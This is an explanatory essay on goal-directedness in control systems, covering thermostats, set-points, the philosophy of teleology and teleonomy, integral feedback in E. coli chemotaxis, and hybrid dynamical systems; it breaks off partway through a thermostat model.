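# Goal-directedness in simple control systems, from thermostats to bacterial chemotaxis

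## What it would mean for a simple controller to have a goal

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by turning a heater on and off. *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims towards food although it cannot sense which direction the food is in. It alternates nearly straight runs with brief random turns, and a small network of proteins makes the turns less frequent while conditions are improving. Biologists call movement up or down a chemical gradient chemotaxis. The thermostat and the bacterium are both controllers because each measures a quantity and changes its own activity in response.

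People say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 °C, and biologists write that bacteria seek nutrients. Whether such statements are literally true is disputed, and so is which goal each system has if they are. The thermostat's goal might be 20 °C throughout the room, 20 °C at its sensor, or the comfort of the people inside. The bacterium's possible goals range from reaching a higher concentration of sugar to producing more bacteria. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that the same difficulty arises for a cheetah, whose goal could equally be to catch prey or to have offspring, depending on the time span considered.

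Many biologists regard "bacteria seek nutrients" as a metaphor for behaviour that looks purposeful, but others now disagree. Bourrat and Barron report that the biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett have argued that engineers have had a sound science of purposive mechanisms since the 1940s and that biologists should catch up. That science grew out of the study of feedback.

### The feedback loop

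Suppose the occupant of a room sets the thermostat to 20 °C and somebody opens a window. The cold air is a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the temperature away from the chosen value. A sensor registers the fall. The thermostat compares the measured temperature with the chosen one and, because it is lower, switches on the heater. The heater is the actuator, the part that acts on the world. The sensor registers the rise as the room warms, and the thermostat switches the heater off once the room is back at 20 °C.

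Engineers call the system a loop because the sensor measures the heater's effect on the room, and that measurement becomes the next input. They call the feedback negative because the correction opposes the deviation. If the connections were reversed so that the heater ran whenever the room was too warm, the same parts would drive the temperature further from 20 °C.

The thermostat can compensate for an open window without being able to detect one. An open window, a frosty night and a badly fitted door all lower the temperature it measures, and it responds to each by turning on the heater. Its control is limited by the heater's capacity, so in a hard enough frost the room cools even with the heater running continuously.

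Physiologists describe the body in similar terms. According to *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015), Claude Bernard proposed, rather abstractly, that the body's internal environment stays constant, and Walter Cannon later made the idea concrete and named it homeostasis. In Lumen Learning's teaching text, a "control center" compares a measured value with its normal range, and an "effector" reverses the change when the value strays too far.

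### Explicit and implicit set-points

A feedback loop keeps a quantity, called the controlled variable, near a given value. The set-point is the value to which that variable returns after a disturbance. In an electronic thermostat, the set-point exists as a separate signal, called a reference value. The occupant enters 20, a circuit stores the number, and the controller calculates how far the measured temperature is from it. Other systems return to a value that no part of them stores. Their set-point is implicit, meaning that it results from the rates or thresholds of their processes.

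Body weight shows how a set-point can exist without a reference value. In 1977 David Wirtshafter and John Davis asked whether the steady weight of rats requires one, and Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, supplies the mathematics. A rat of stable weight receives tastier food, which adds a constant stimulus to eat, of strength s. Let W be the weight that the rat has gained since then. The gain itself inhibits eating, with strength h per unit of weight, and a constant g converts the remaining drive into growth:

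dW/dt = g(s − hW)

At first W is zero and the rat gains weight at the rate gs. As W grows the inhibition grows with it, until hW equals s and the gain stops. The solution is

W(t) = (s/h)(1 − e^(−ght))

and as time passes the exponential term shrinks to nothing, leaving W = s/h. With s = 10 and h = 0.5 the rat ends up 20 units heavier, and doubling h halves the gain. If an experimenter starves the rat below its new weight, hW falls short of s and the weight climbs back. Yet nothing in the rat holds the number s/h or compares anything with it.

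The rival model adds a reference value r. The controller compares the feedback signal hW with r, and the difference, called the error, drives the correction. Wirtshafter and Davis kept the name "set point" for r and called s/h a "settling point". As Geary notes, r enters the loop from outside, while the loop itself produces s/h. If "set-point" is used more widely to mean any value to which a variable returns, a settling point is an implicit set-point.

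A controller can also hold a variable at a value other than the reference value. If the correction is proportional to the error, it vanishes when the error does. Offsetting a constant disturbance requires a constant correction, so some error must remain, and the rat settles at a weight other than the one r specifies. A stronger feedback signal reduces this error but does not eliminate it. Controllers that also add up the error over time hold the variable much closer to the reference value, and proportional control with this addition is the most common kind in engineering.

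Watching a variable return to its old value therefore does not reveal whether the system contains a reference value. Rats with damage to the lateral hypothalamus keep a lower weight than normal and return to it when something forces them away. The damage may have lowered a reference value, but a stronger feedback process would have the same effect. Rats with damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus grow fat on ordinary food, but on sufficiently unpalatable food they weigh no more than healthy rats. A weaker stimulus s readily explains this, whereas the model with a reference value does not. Geary, however, thinks that a changed reference value better explains people's difficulty keeping weight off after a diet. Wirtshafter and Davis held that only finding the neural signal itself would justify belief in a reference value, and four decades later Geary reported that nobody had found it.

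### End state, set-point, function and goal

A marble released at the rim of a bowl rolls down and eventually stops at the bottom. This is its end state, the condition in which a process stops. The marble reaches it from any point on the rim and returns to it after a nudge, but few people would say the marble has a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that the philosopher Ernest Nagel added a condition to his account of goal-directedness to exclude cases like this one, in which the result just follows from a simple physical law. Okasha calls the condition "somewhat obscure". The trouble is that, from outside, the marble's return looks much like a room's return to 20 °C.

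Nagel's example of genuine goal-directedness was the water content of human blood, a set-point that the body maintains at about 90 per cent. When a person sweats heavily or drinks a litre of water, the kidneys alter their output and the proportion recovers. If the kidneys fail, it drifts, although the laws of physics are the same. No part of the marble or the bowl makes such an adjustment. A thermostat does not always need to make one either. On a mild day the room may settle at 20 °C with the heater off throughout, and 20 °C is then an end state that the thermostat has not had to maintain.

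A function is what a part or an activity is for. Okasha remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, since antlers are a structure and do not do anything themselves. There are two main accounts of what "for" means here. On the first, a function is a contribution to some goal of the whole system. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, gives the example of shivering, which contributes to a body temperature of 37 °C. On the second, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. The choice of account affects what counts as a function in particular cases. Turtles dig nests in the sand with their flippers, but Gould and Vrba (1982) would deny that digging is a function of the flippers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*.

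A goal is what a system pursues. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave the example of a salmon's journey, whose goal is to reach the stream where the fish hatched. This goal differs from an end state like the marble's because the salmon will head for the stream even if it has dried up. The salmon also doesn't need to hold any quantity steady. Its journey ends when it arrives, whereas a thermostat has to keep the temperature at its set-point after reaching it. We also readily attribute the goal of a behaviour to the animal itself. If we accept that the goal of a swallow's migration is a warmer climate, we will also accept that the swallow has that goal when it flies south.

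Goal and function often coincide, as they seem to when a bird dances to attract a mate. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that they can differ, using the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant, so Wright took constant light to be their goal. He thought the function of the movement was to maintain a steady supply of oxygen, which varies with sunlight. Okasha corrects this account of the function, saying that light is the main cue but that selection more likely favoured the movement because it helps the plankton escape predators. Goal and function still differ after this correction, because plankton in a laboratory tank would follow the light of a lamp even with no predators nearby.

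Bacteria gather where food is plentiful, which could be merely an end state. Their feedback loop holds the activity of their receptors steady, not the amount of food around them. Feeding is a plausible function of their swimming. Mayr went further and attributed a goal to a bacterium's movement, that of reaching an area of higher oxygen. A thermostat's set-point and function are fairly clear, but it is unclear whether the device pursues anything. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who objected that people who attribute purpose to self-regulating machines confuse serving a purpose with carrying one out.

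### Why biologists avoided goals, and the word "teleonomy"

Teleology, from the Greek *telos*, is explanation by goals or purposes. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, trace how it came to make biologists uneasy. One worry was that it seems to make a later event cause an earlier one, as when a turtle is said to come ashore because it will lay eggs there. A mind that foresees the outcome would remove the puzzle, but most organisms and organs have no such mind.

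Teleology was also associated with doubtful theories. Around 1900 the embryologist Hans Driesch explained the apparently goal-directed growth of embryos by an "entelechy" beyond physics and chemistry, continuing the vitalist view that these can never fully account for life. Henri Bergson and others held that evolution itself strives, perhaps towards greater complexity or towards mankind. Darwin's theory did not settle the matter at once. It removed the need for a designer but still let biologists ask what an organ is good for, so the botanist Asa Gray could praise Darwin for bringing natural science back to teleology. In the following decades many biologists lost confidence in natural selection, and theories of directed evolution flourished.

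By the late 1950s vitalism had almost vanished from professional biology, but biologists were still embarrassed by purposive language. In a 1958 chapter on adaptation, Colin Pittendrigh, a biologist who studied behaviour, recalled that for a while his colleagues would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them. He thought this scruple was mistaken, since a biologist can describe a mechanism as directed to an end without claiming that the end causes anything. To mark the difference, he suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic". In a letter to Mayr, quoted in part in The Information Philosopher's *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, he explained that he had wanted a way to mention the "end-directedness of a perfectly respectable mechanistic system" without giving offence.

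His chapter credits the engineers who built "end-seeking automata" with making teleological language respectable. According to Nahas, he was thinking of a 1943 paper in which Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tied purposive behaviour to negative feedback. Nahas finds the earlier suggestion that a device like a thermostat might count as teleological in articles from 1916 and 1917 by the psychologist Howard Warren and the philosopher Ralph Perry. Perry himself had doubts. He argued that a thermostat's response restores the temperature, but that this gives no reason to think the response occurs for the sake of restoring it. He looked for real purpose in animals that learn which actions succeed.

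The psychologist Floyd Allport used the word "teleonomic" before Pittendrigh did. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, found it in a 1937 paper in which Allport wanted to describe people by what they seem to be trying to do, without positing inner traits as the causes. Hennig thinks the valuable part of both proposals is that they separate description from explanation, because a biologist has to identify something as end-directed before natural selection or any other theory can explain it.

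Later writers used the word "teleonomy" in different ways. Mayr confined it to processes controlled by a program, chiefly a genetic one. George Williams used it for the study of adaptation, and Jacques Monod for the "project" of self-reproduction that he saw in every living thing. Dresow and Love conclude that it is basically a synonym for goal-directedness, with no agreed boundary, and that biologists have no consensus on what goal-directedness is. Pittendrigh's proposal made it respectable to call a bacterium end-directed, but did not include an explanation of what would make that description true.

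### Five views of what a goal is

Philosophers and scientists have offered five main accounts. On the behavioural view, to have a goal is to reach the same outcome from many starting points and get back on course after disturbances. A second view identifies the goal with a reference value inside the controller, which the feedback loop compares with its measurements. On the historical view, a system's goal is the effect for which natural selection favoured it or a designer built it. A more restrictive account holds that only self-maintaining systems have goals, meaning systems whose own activity produces the conditions they need to continue existing. Finally, some hold that a goal belongs to an observer's description of a system, not to the system itself.

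## How E. coli steers and what its set-point regulates

The feedback loop in *E. coli* keeps receptor activity steady, rather than the food supply. The bacterium moves towards food because the loop takes time to adjust to changes in the concentration it senses.

### Runs and tumbles

An *E. coli* cell has six to eight flagella, stiff corkscrew filaments that each have a rotary motor at the base. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* (Othmer, Xin and Xue, 2013) collects measurements of how the cell swims. While the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a run, which lasts about a second on average. When motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second. The next run starts in a random direction, which in a thin liquid is on average 68° from the last. Water molecules also knock the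 cell off course by as much as 90° in ten seconds, so it could not hold a heading for long even if it never tumbled.

The cell is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, an online teaching text, explains that the cell instead senses how the concentration changes over time as it swims. When the concentration of an attractant, a chemical the bacterium swims towards, is rising, the cell tumbles less often. Runs that happen to point towards higher concentrations therefore last longer than the others, and a population drifts in that direction.

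### From the attractant to the motors

Receptors in the cell membrane bind the attractant. *E. coli* has five kinds. The most common are Tar, which binds the amino acid aspartate, and Tsr, which binds the amino acid serine. On the inner side of the membrane, the receptors form stable complexes with CheA, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins (a kinase). Each complex switches between an active and an inactive state. In the active state, CheA picks up phosphate groups and passes them to a small protein, CheY. CheY then diffuses to the motors, binds to them and makes clockwise rotation more likely, which causes tumbling. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate from CheY, so the signal fades unless CheA renews it.

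When attractant binds, fewer receptor complexes are active, so CheA passes fewer phosphate groups to CheY. CheZ continues to remove phosphate from CheY, so the amount of phosphorylated CheY falls. The motors then turn clockwise less often and the run lasts longer. The effect reaches the motors after about 0.2 seconds. A repellent has the opposite effect on the receptors and makes a tumble more likely.

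Mutants bear out this order of events. Rao, Kirby and Arkin (2004), in *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, report that *E. coli* without CheY runs and never tumbles, as it should if phosphorylated CheY causes the tumbling. (In *Bacillus subtilis*, where attractants activate CheA, cells without CheY only tumble.)

On its own, this pathway would make the tumbling rate depend on the current attractant concentration, but a cell climbing a gradient needs to respond to whether the concentration is higher than it was a moment ago. In a medium rich in attractant, nearly all the complexes would be inactive, the cell would hardly tumble, and a further rise would have little effect. Yet *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* (Hansen, Endres and Wingreen, 2008) cites experiments in which *E. coli* responds to changes in aspartate at concentrations from 3.2 nanomolar to 10 millimolar, a three-millionfold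 range. Something must therefore restore the receptors to a responsive state at each new concentration.

### The slow loop

Two enzymes do this by changing the receptors. CheR attaches methyl groups to them and CheB removes them. Each methyl group makes the complex more likely to be active, so methylation counteracts the attractant's effect. CheR acts mainly on inactive receptors and CheB mainly on active ones.

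When the cell enters a solution with a higher, constant concentration of attractant, many receptors become inactive. CheR then has more receptors to work on and CheB has fewer, so the number of methyl groups rises and receptor activity returns to its earlier level, even though the attractant is still there. This recovery is called adaptation. If the attractant disappears, the extra methyl groups make the receptors too active until CheB removes them.

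Either enzyme is useless without the other. According to Rao and colleagues, cells without CheR only run and cells without CheB only tumble.

Adaptation depends on CheB's preference for active receptors. CheA also phosphorylates CheB, as it does CheY, and this makes CheB nearly a hundred times more active. Higher receptor activity therefore speeds up the enzyme that lowers it. But *E. coli* still adapts without this phosphorylation, and Rao and colleagues think that it probably affects the resting activity and the speed of the response.

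### The simplest model

Let *a* be receptor activity, the fraction of receptor complexes that are active, and let *m* be the methylation level, here the average number of methyl groups per receptor. Hansen and colleagues assume that CheR adds methyl groups at a rate proportional to the inactive fraction, 1 − a, and that CheB removes them at a rate proportional to the active fraction. If we leave out the binding and unbinding of the enzymes, which they also model, the methylation level obeys

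dm/dt = kR(1 − a) − kB·a

where kR and kB stand for the strength of the two enzymes. Multiplying out gives kR − (kR + kB)a, and taking kR + kB outside a bracket gives

dm/dt = (kR + kB)(a* − a), with a* = kR/(kR + kB)

The methylation level rises while activity is below a*, falls while it is above, and stays constant only when the two are equal. Since methylation raises activity, both changes bring activity back towards a*, which is therefore the set-point. Attractant concentration does not appear in the equation, so a change in attractant alters activity and triggers the adjustment but does not affect the level to which activity returns.

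Suppose kR is 0.1 and kB is 0.2 per second, values chosen for easy arithmetic. Then a* = 0.1/0.3 = 1/3, so the resting cell has a third of its complexes active, the same fraction as in Hansen and colleagues' simulations. When attractant lowers activity to 0.1, CheR adds methyl groups at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per second and CheB removes them at 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per second, so the methylation level rises at 0.07 per second.

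Hansen and colleagues relate activity to methylation with the formula a = 1/(1 + e^F), where F is the difference in energy between the active and inactive states. Attractant raises F and methyl groups lower it. An activity of 1/3 corresponds to F = 0.69 and an activity of 0.1 to F = 2.20, so the attractant in this example has raised F by about 1.5. Receptors work in clusters that switch together, and the effects of their methyl groups add up. We assume, only for this example, that one more methyl group on each receptor lowers F by 5. The cell then recovers as follows.

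| Time | Receptor activity *a* | Methyl groups added per receptor | Rate of methylation per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attractant | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Just after | 0.10 | 0 | 0.07 |
| After 3 seconds | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| After 8 seconds | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Fully adapted | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0 |

The cell returns to its old activity but with a higher methylation level. The extra 0.30 methyl groups lower F by 1.5, cancelling the attractant's effect. They also remain as a record of the richer surroundings, so biologists describe methylation as the bacterium's short-term memory.

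### Why no error remains

Adding up the changes in *m* from time 0 to time t gives

m(t) = m(0) + (kR + kB) ∫ (a* − a) dt

The difference a* − a is the error, and the methylation level is a running total of it. Feedback that corrects in proportion to such a total is called integral feedback. Unlike the proportional controller in the model of the rat's weight, it leaves no lasting error, because the accumulated methylation that provides the correction persists after the error has gone. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, note that engineers also use integral control to remove a lasting offset between the desired and actual signals.

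This result requires both enzymes to respond only to receptor activity. Biocircuits analyzes a version in which CheB also removes methyl groups from inactive receptors. Adding attractant increases the number of methylated but inactive receptors, so the total rate at which CheB removes methyl groups depends on attractant concentration as well as activity, and the cell settles at a lower activity when the concentration is higher. Adjusting the amounts of the enzymes could restore exact adaptation between two particular concentrations, but the same amounts would not work for another pair.

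### A set-point inside the cell

In this model the set-point is a level of receptor activity, not a concentration of food. Activity settles at 1/3 in a uniform solution with little aspartate and in one with a hundred times as much, provided that the receptors still have room for methyl groups. The cell therefore tumbles equally often in both. The methylation loop lies entirely within the cell and does not change the aspartate outside, unlike a thermostat's loop, which includes the room.

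A larger loop also passes through the surroundings, because where the cell swims determines the concentration its receptors detect next. A rise in attractant lengthens the run, and a longer run up the gradient takes the cell into a still higher concentration, so this loop does not hold the concentration at a fixed value.

The value 1/3 is an implicit set-point. It follows from the relative strength of CheR and CheB, and no molecule in the cell represents it. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, who proposed the mechanism, do write that activity is "continuously compared to a reference" value. In their simplified model CheR works at a constant maximum speed VR, while CheB, whose maximum speed is VB, binds only to active receptors. Activity then settles at

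K·VR/(VB − VR)

where K measures how readily CheB binds. The "reference" is this expression, the activity at which the two reactions happen to balance. The comparison is the net effect of one enzyme adding methyl groups while another removes them.

A change in either enzyme therefore moves the set-point. If kB falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in the simple model while kR stays at 0.1, a* becomes 0.1/0.2 = 1/2. The cell still adapts as exactly as before, but to a higher activity, so it tumbles more often at rest.

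### Climbing depends on an error

Integral feedback removes the error completely only if the disturbance is constant. A cell swimming steadily uphill meets more attractant every second, so its methylation level has to keep rising. Let v be the rate at which it must rise to keep activity constant at some value. Setting dm/dt equal to v gives

a = a* − v/(kR + kB)

If the climb requires 0.03 additional methyl groups per receptor per second, activity stays at 0.33 − 0.03/0.3 = 0.23, below the set-point, for as long as the climb continues at this pace. Lower activity means less phosphorylated CheY and fewer tumbles, so the cell runs for longer. When the cell passes the top of the gradient or turns aside, the attractant concentration stops rising, activity returns to 1/3 and tumbling returns to its usual rate.

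The bacterium could not climb a gradient if its regulation were perfect. With much faster enzymes, the offset would shrink towards zero, and a cell swimming up the gradient would tumble as often as one making no progress. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) argues that, in real navigation, the feedback guarantees a return to the resting state only when the input stays constant, and that a swimming cell's own behaviour can keep its sensors away from that state.

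The formula makes the offset proportional to v, and so to how fast conditions are changing. Measurements agree with it on this point. Othmer and colleagues report that the motors' bias towards running varies with the rate at which attractant is filling the receptors, provided the gradient is steep enough to have any effect and the concentration is near the middle of the receptors' range.

When the model cell swims down an attractant gradient, its activity is above 1/3 and the formula predicts shorter runs. Real cells shorten their runs less than predicted because they respond only to large decreases in attractant, and most natural gradients are too gentle to produce one. *E. coli* therefore climbs mainly by extending runs up the gradient, while runs down it last about as long as runs in a uniform solution.

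### A memory of a few seconds

The response to a brief pulse of attractant shows how far back in time the bacterium compares concentrations. At rest, according to Othmer and colleagues, a motor turns counterclockwise with a probability of 0.64. After a small pulse, this probability starts to rise at about 0.2 seconds and peaks at 0.4 seconds. It falls below its resting value at one second, reaches its lowest point at 1.5 seconds and returns to 0.64 after about four seconds. Counterclockwise rotation makes the cell run, so the pulse favours running for the first second and tumbling for roughly the next three.

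For small stimuli, we can treat any history of concentrations as a series of pulses whose effects add up. Higher concentrations during the last second make the cell more likely to continue its run, while higher concentrations during the three seconds before that make it less likely to. The two effects must be equal in total, since otherwise a constant concentration would permanently change the tumbling rate and the cell would not adapt. The cell therefore in effect compares the average concentration over the last second with the average over the preceding three.

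Suppose, as a rough model, that the cell compares the latest concentration with the average over the previous three seconds. If it meets 10, 11, 12 and 13 units in successive seconds, the difference is 13 − 11 = 2, and the run continues. If it swims the other way and meets 13, 12, 11 and 10, the difference is 10 − 12 = −2, which favours a tumble, though a real cell may not respond to such a gentle decline. A constant concentration gives a difference of zero, whether it is 10 units or 1,000.

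In the methylation model, the length of this memory depends on how quickly a small error shrinks, which is set by the sum of kR and kB, while the set-point a* depends only on their ratio. With the numbers used above, a small error shrinks to about a third of its size in three seconds. Doubling both kR and kB halves that time and leaves a* at 1/3. It also halves the offset in a steady climb, so a cell with a shorter memory has a weaker signal to steer by.

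A memory much longer than ten seconds would include concentrations the cell met while swimming in an unrelated direction, because jostling by water molecules can turn it through a right angle in that time. Averaging over some time is still useful, because molecules arrive at the receptors irregularly. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes integral feedback as a way to measure the rate of change while smoothing out rapid fluctuations. More CheR shortens the adaptation time and reduces the smoothing.

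Adaptation to a large stimulus takes far longer than four seconds, often many minutes, because it requires more methylation. A dose that fills most of the receptors brings activity close to zero, and the model's methylation level then rises at its maximum rate, kR. At 0.1 per second, adding three methyl groups to every receptor takes 30 seconds, whereas the small disturbance in the table needed only 0.30 of a group. The enzymes in real cells are slower than in this example, so adaptation takes longer.

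### Evidence that adaptation is robust

Before 1997, theorists had explained adaptation by assuming that the cell's reaction rates had exactly the right values. Barkai and Leibler doubted that a bacterium could depend on such fine tuning, and they tested their alternative in simulations. Their full model had nine rate constants and three protein concentrations, with 10,000 receptor complexes, 2,000 molecules of CheB and 200 of CheR per cell. They changed all these parameters at random to produce 6,157 versions of the model, gave each a saturating dose of attractant and measured how closely activity returned to its value before the dose.

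When they doubled or halved every parameter, over 80 per cent of the altered versions still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. They could also change most rate constants, one at a time, by several orders of magnitude with little effect on this precision. The time needed to adapt, however, varied widely between versions, and so, in this mechanism, does the activity to which the cell returns. The mechanism can therefore work without fine tuning, but a simulation cannot establish that *E. coli* uses it.

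Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested the prediction in living cells in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*. They engineered bacteria in which an added chemical controlled the production of CheR, filmed them before and after a saturating dose of attractant, and counted tumbles. In the values that Biocircuits took from their published graphs, as CheR rose from 0.4 to 5.7 times its normal level, the resting tumbling frequency rose from 0.19 to 0.65 per second and the adaptation time fell from 22 minutes to 1 minute. The precision of adaptation, the ratio of the tumbling frequencies before the stimulus and after recovery, stayed between 0.82 and 1.16, where 1 is perfect. Cells without CheR did not tumble.

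The simple model accounts for all three results. Let kR = 0.1 stand for the normal amount of CheR, with kB fixed at 0.2. At 0.4 times that amount a* is about 0.16, and at 5.7 times it is about 0.74, a rise of more than fourfold. The tumbling frequency rose a little over threefold, which agrees reasonably well because tumbling need not be strictly proportional to activity. The model also implies that the recovery time after a saturating dose is inversely proportional to kR, so the amount of CheR multiplied by the adaptation time should be constant. This product stays between about 9 and 11 minutes from 0.4 to 3.3 times the normal level, but drops to about 6 at the highest levels.

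The scatter in precision is a reason for some caution, because a ratio of 0.82 is an error of nearly a fifth. But the scatter shows no trend with CheR, and it is small compared with the threefold change in resting frequency and the twentyfold change in adaptation time. Alon and colleagues concluded that precision is robust and the other two properties are not.

Cells that haven't been engineered also differ in this way. Barkai and Leibler cite a 1976 observation that genetically identical bacteria all adapt, though their resting tumbling frequencies and adaptation times differ. A cell has only about 200 molecules of CheR, so chance alone will give some cells noticeably more than others. In the simple model, a cell with half the normal amount has a set-point of 0.2, a cell with one and a half times the normal amount has a set-point of 0.43, and each returns reliably to its own value. *E. coli*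 therefore has no single activity level to which all cells return.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, used control theory to explain the robustness. They showed that integral feedback is built into the structure of Barkai and Leibler's model and so does not depend on the parameter values. They also argued that any system that adapts perfectly and robustly must contain some form of integral feedback. If they are right, Alon and colleagues' experiment supports the presence of integral feedback even if the particular model is wrong. Later work could revise the chemistry of CheR and CheB, but some quantity in the cell would still have to add up the error. However, the argument concerns perfect adaptation, which real cells only approximate.

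### Where adaptation fails

A receptor has a limited number of sites for methyl groups. As they fill up, fewer are available to CheR and it slows down, so the rate of methylation starts to depend on the methylation level as well as on activity. If crowding halves CheR's effective rate from 0.1 to 0.05, the balance point falls from 1/3 to 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. More attractant will lower it further, so the set-point now depends on the surroundings.

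Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, measured how soon this happens. They attached fluorescent labels to CheY and CheZ. When CheY carries a phosphate group, it binds CheZ, which brings the labels together and changes the colour of the emitted light. The light therefore indicates how active CheA is. They kept the cells on a glass slip under flowing liquid and added one of several attractants, including amino acids and sugars. For every attractant, activity recovered less fully after stronger stimuli. Adaptation was highly precise for aspartate and for a close chemical relative used in many earlier experiments, but this precision seems to be the exception among attractants.

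To find the cause, Neumann and colleagues studied a mutant without CheB. Its receptors are almost fully modified, so its activity at a given concentration shows roughly the most that a normal cell could recover. Normal cells failed to adapt fully at roughly the same high concentrations of attractant that suppressed the mutant's activity. Their adaptation began to fall short at somewhat lower concentrations, as expected if CheR slows down before the last methylation sites are filled.

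In simulations by Hansen and colleagues, receptors that bind attractant more weakly in their inactive state can reach a different limit, filling with attractant before they run out of methylation sites. Their activity still returns to a*, but further attractant has no effect because it has nowhere to bind. Clusters that contain both Tar and Tsr reach either limit only at higher concentrations. Tsr binds this attractant only weakly, so it supplies spare methylation sites at low concentrations and still responds at high concentrations, after Tar is full.

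A cell can find food without returning exactly to its set-point, as long as it comes back to a level from which it can both run and tumble. Neumann and colleagues simulated 4,000 bacteria in a gradient with a central peak. Lowering the precision of this return to about 60 per cent barely slowed the cells' progress towards the peak, although even a modest reduction left them more widely scattered around it. They could still climb because their CheY signal stayed within the range to which the motors respond. Below about 60 per cent, they ran almost continuously and gathered poorly.

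Precision fell especially far for serine and cysteine, another amino acid that Tsr detects. *E. coli* has trouble following gradients of either above roughly 0.1 millimolar, and Neumann and colleagues found that both slowed growth in their cultures in the same range. They speculate that natural selection favoured poor adaptation here because it keeps cells from gathering where these amino acids are harmful. The match in concentrations fits this explanation but could be a coincidence, since receptors also run out of places for methyl groups at high concentrations of harmless attractants.

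## Set-points and timers as hybrid dynamical systems

The methylation equation describes smooth change, but a swimming bacterium also switches abruptly between running and tumbling, as a heater switches on and off. A hybrid dynamical system is a mathematical model that contains both kinds of change. We can use such models to compare the thermostat and the bacterium part by part, and to work out what it would mean for each to reach its goal.

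### Flows and jumps

Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel (2009), in *Robust Stability and Control for Systems That Combine Continuous-Time and Discrete-Time Dynamics*, build a hybrid system from four parts. Let x be the state of the system, a list of every variable that affects what happens next. The flow set C contains the states in which x can change continuously, and the flow map F gives its rate of change there. The jump set D contains the states from which x can change in an instant, and the jump map G gives its value after the change, written x⁺:

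dx/dt = F(x) while x is in C

x⁺ = G(x) when x is in D

The two sets may overlap, and in a state that belongs to both, the system can either flow or jump.

Goebel and colleagues model a group of fireflies as a hybrid system. Each firefly has an internal clock that rises from 0 to 1. When a clock reaches 1, that firefly flashes and its clock returns to 0, while the flash increases every other firefly's clock by a fixed percentage. If the increase is 10 per cent and two clocks stand at 1 and 0.6, the flash changes them to 0 and 0.66. Repeated flashes can synchronize the whole group from almost any starting point. Each clock is a timer, a variable that measures elapsed time and permits or triggers a jump.

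For a heater, the state must include a variable for the mode, which is either on or off. The mode changes only at a jump and stays constant while the temperature flows.

Modelling a change as a sudden switch is often a simplification. *Modeling and Analyzing Biomolecular Networks* (Alur, Belta and colleagues, 2002) recommended hybrid models for cells, where a protein may turn on a gene once the protein's concentration passes a threshold. The usual formula for such a gene's activity is a smooth curve, X^ν/(κ^ν + X^ν), where X is the concentration, κ the concentration that gives half the maximum activity, and ν the steepness. A switch approximates this curve well only when ν is large. With ν = 10, activity rises from 2 per cent of the maximum at two thirds of κ to 95 per cent at four thirds of κ, but with ν = 2 it rises only from 31 to 64 per cent. Alur and colleagues noted that biologists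 had little data on the exact shape of these curves, and took that as a reason to prefer the simpler switch.

### Why a switching controller needs a gap or a wait

Suppose a thermostat turns the heater on whenever the room is at or below 20 °C, and off whenever it is at or above 20 °C. A cold room warms to 20 °C, and the heater goes off. But the room is still at 20 °C, so the heater must come on again, then off again. In this model, the thermostat keeps switching forever without any time passing. In a real thermostat, the sensor and relay take time to respond, so it would switch rapidly instead, which engineers call chattering.

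Separating the thresholds removes the problem. If the heater turns off at 21 °C and on at 19 °C, it cannot turn back on until the room has cooled by two degrees. Goebel and colleagues state a general result that covers this case. Under mild conditions, if a hybrid system's state stays within a bounded region, either the system has a solution that jumps forever and never flows, or there is a limit to how many jumps any solution can make in some fixed period. A designer who rules out solutions of the first kind therefore also rules out unlimited switching in a finite time.

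The gap can also be in quantities other than temperature. Some hard disk drives use one controller to move the reading head quickly to the right track and another to hold it there. If the drive switched between them at a single boundary, it could chatter too. In Goebel and colleagues' version, the drive switches to the holding controller only when the head is well inside the region where that controller works, and switches back only if the head leaves that region, so it switches at most twice.

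Infinitely many jumps can also occur in a finite time when some time passes between them. Suppose a model ball is dropped from one metre and keeps half its speed at each bounce. It falls for 0.45 seconds, spends another 0.45 seconds in the air after the first bounce, then 0.23, then 0.11, and so on. These times add up to 1.36 seconds, by which point the model ball has bounced infinitely often. Mathematicians call this Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about dividing a motion into endlessly many steps.

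A minimum waiting time between switches, or dwell time, excludes Zeno behaviour. The designer adds a timer that resets to zero at each switch and blocks the next switch until the timer reaches a given value. A looser rule limits the average switching rate but permits short bursts. For example, it could allow at most three switches plus 0.2 per minute in any period, so that five switches could occur in ten minutes, three of them close together.

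### A thermostat that does not store its set-point

Let the outside temperature be 10 °C, and let the heater be strong enough to bring the room to 30 °C if it ran continuously. The room temperature T approaches whichever of these values applies, at a rate of 0.1 per minute:

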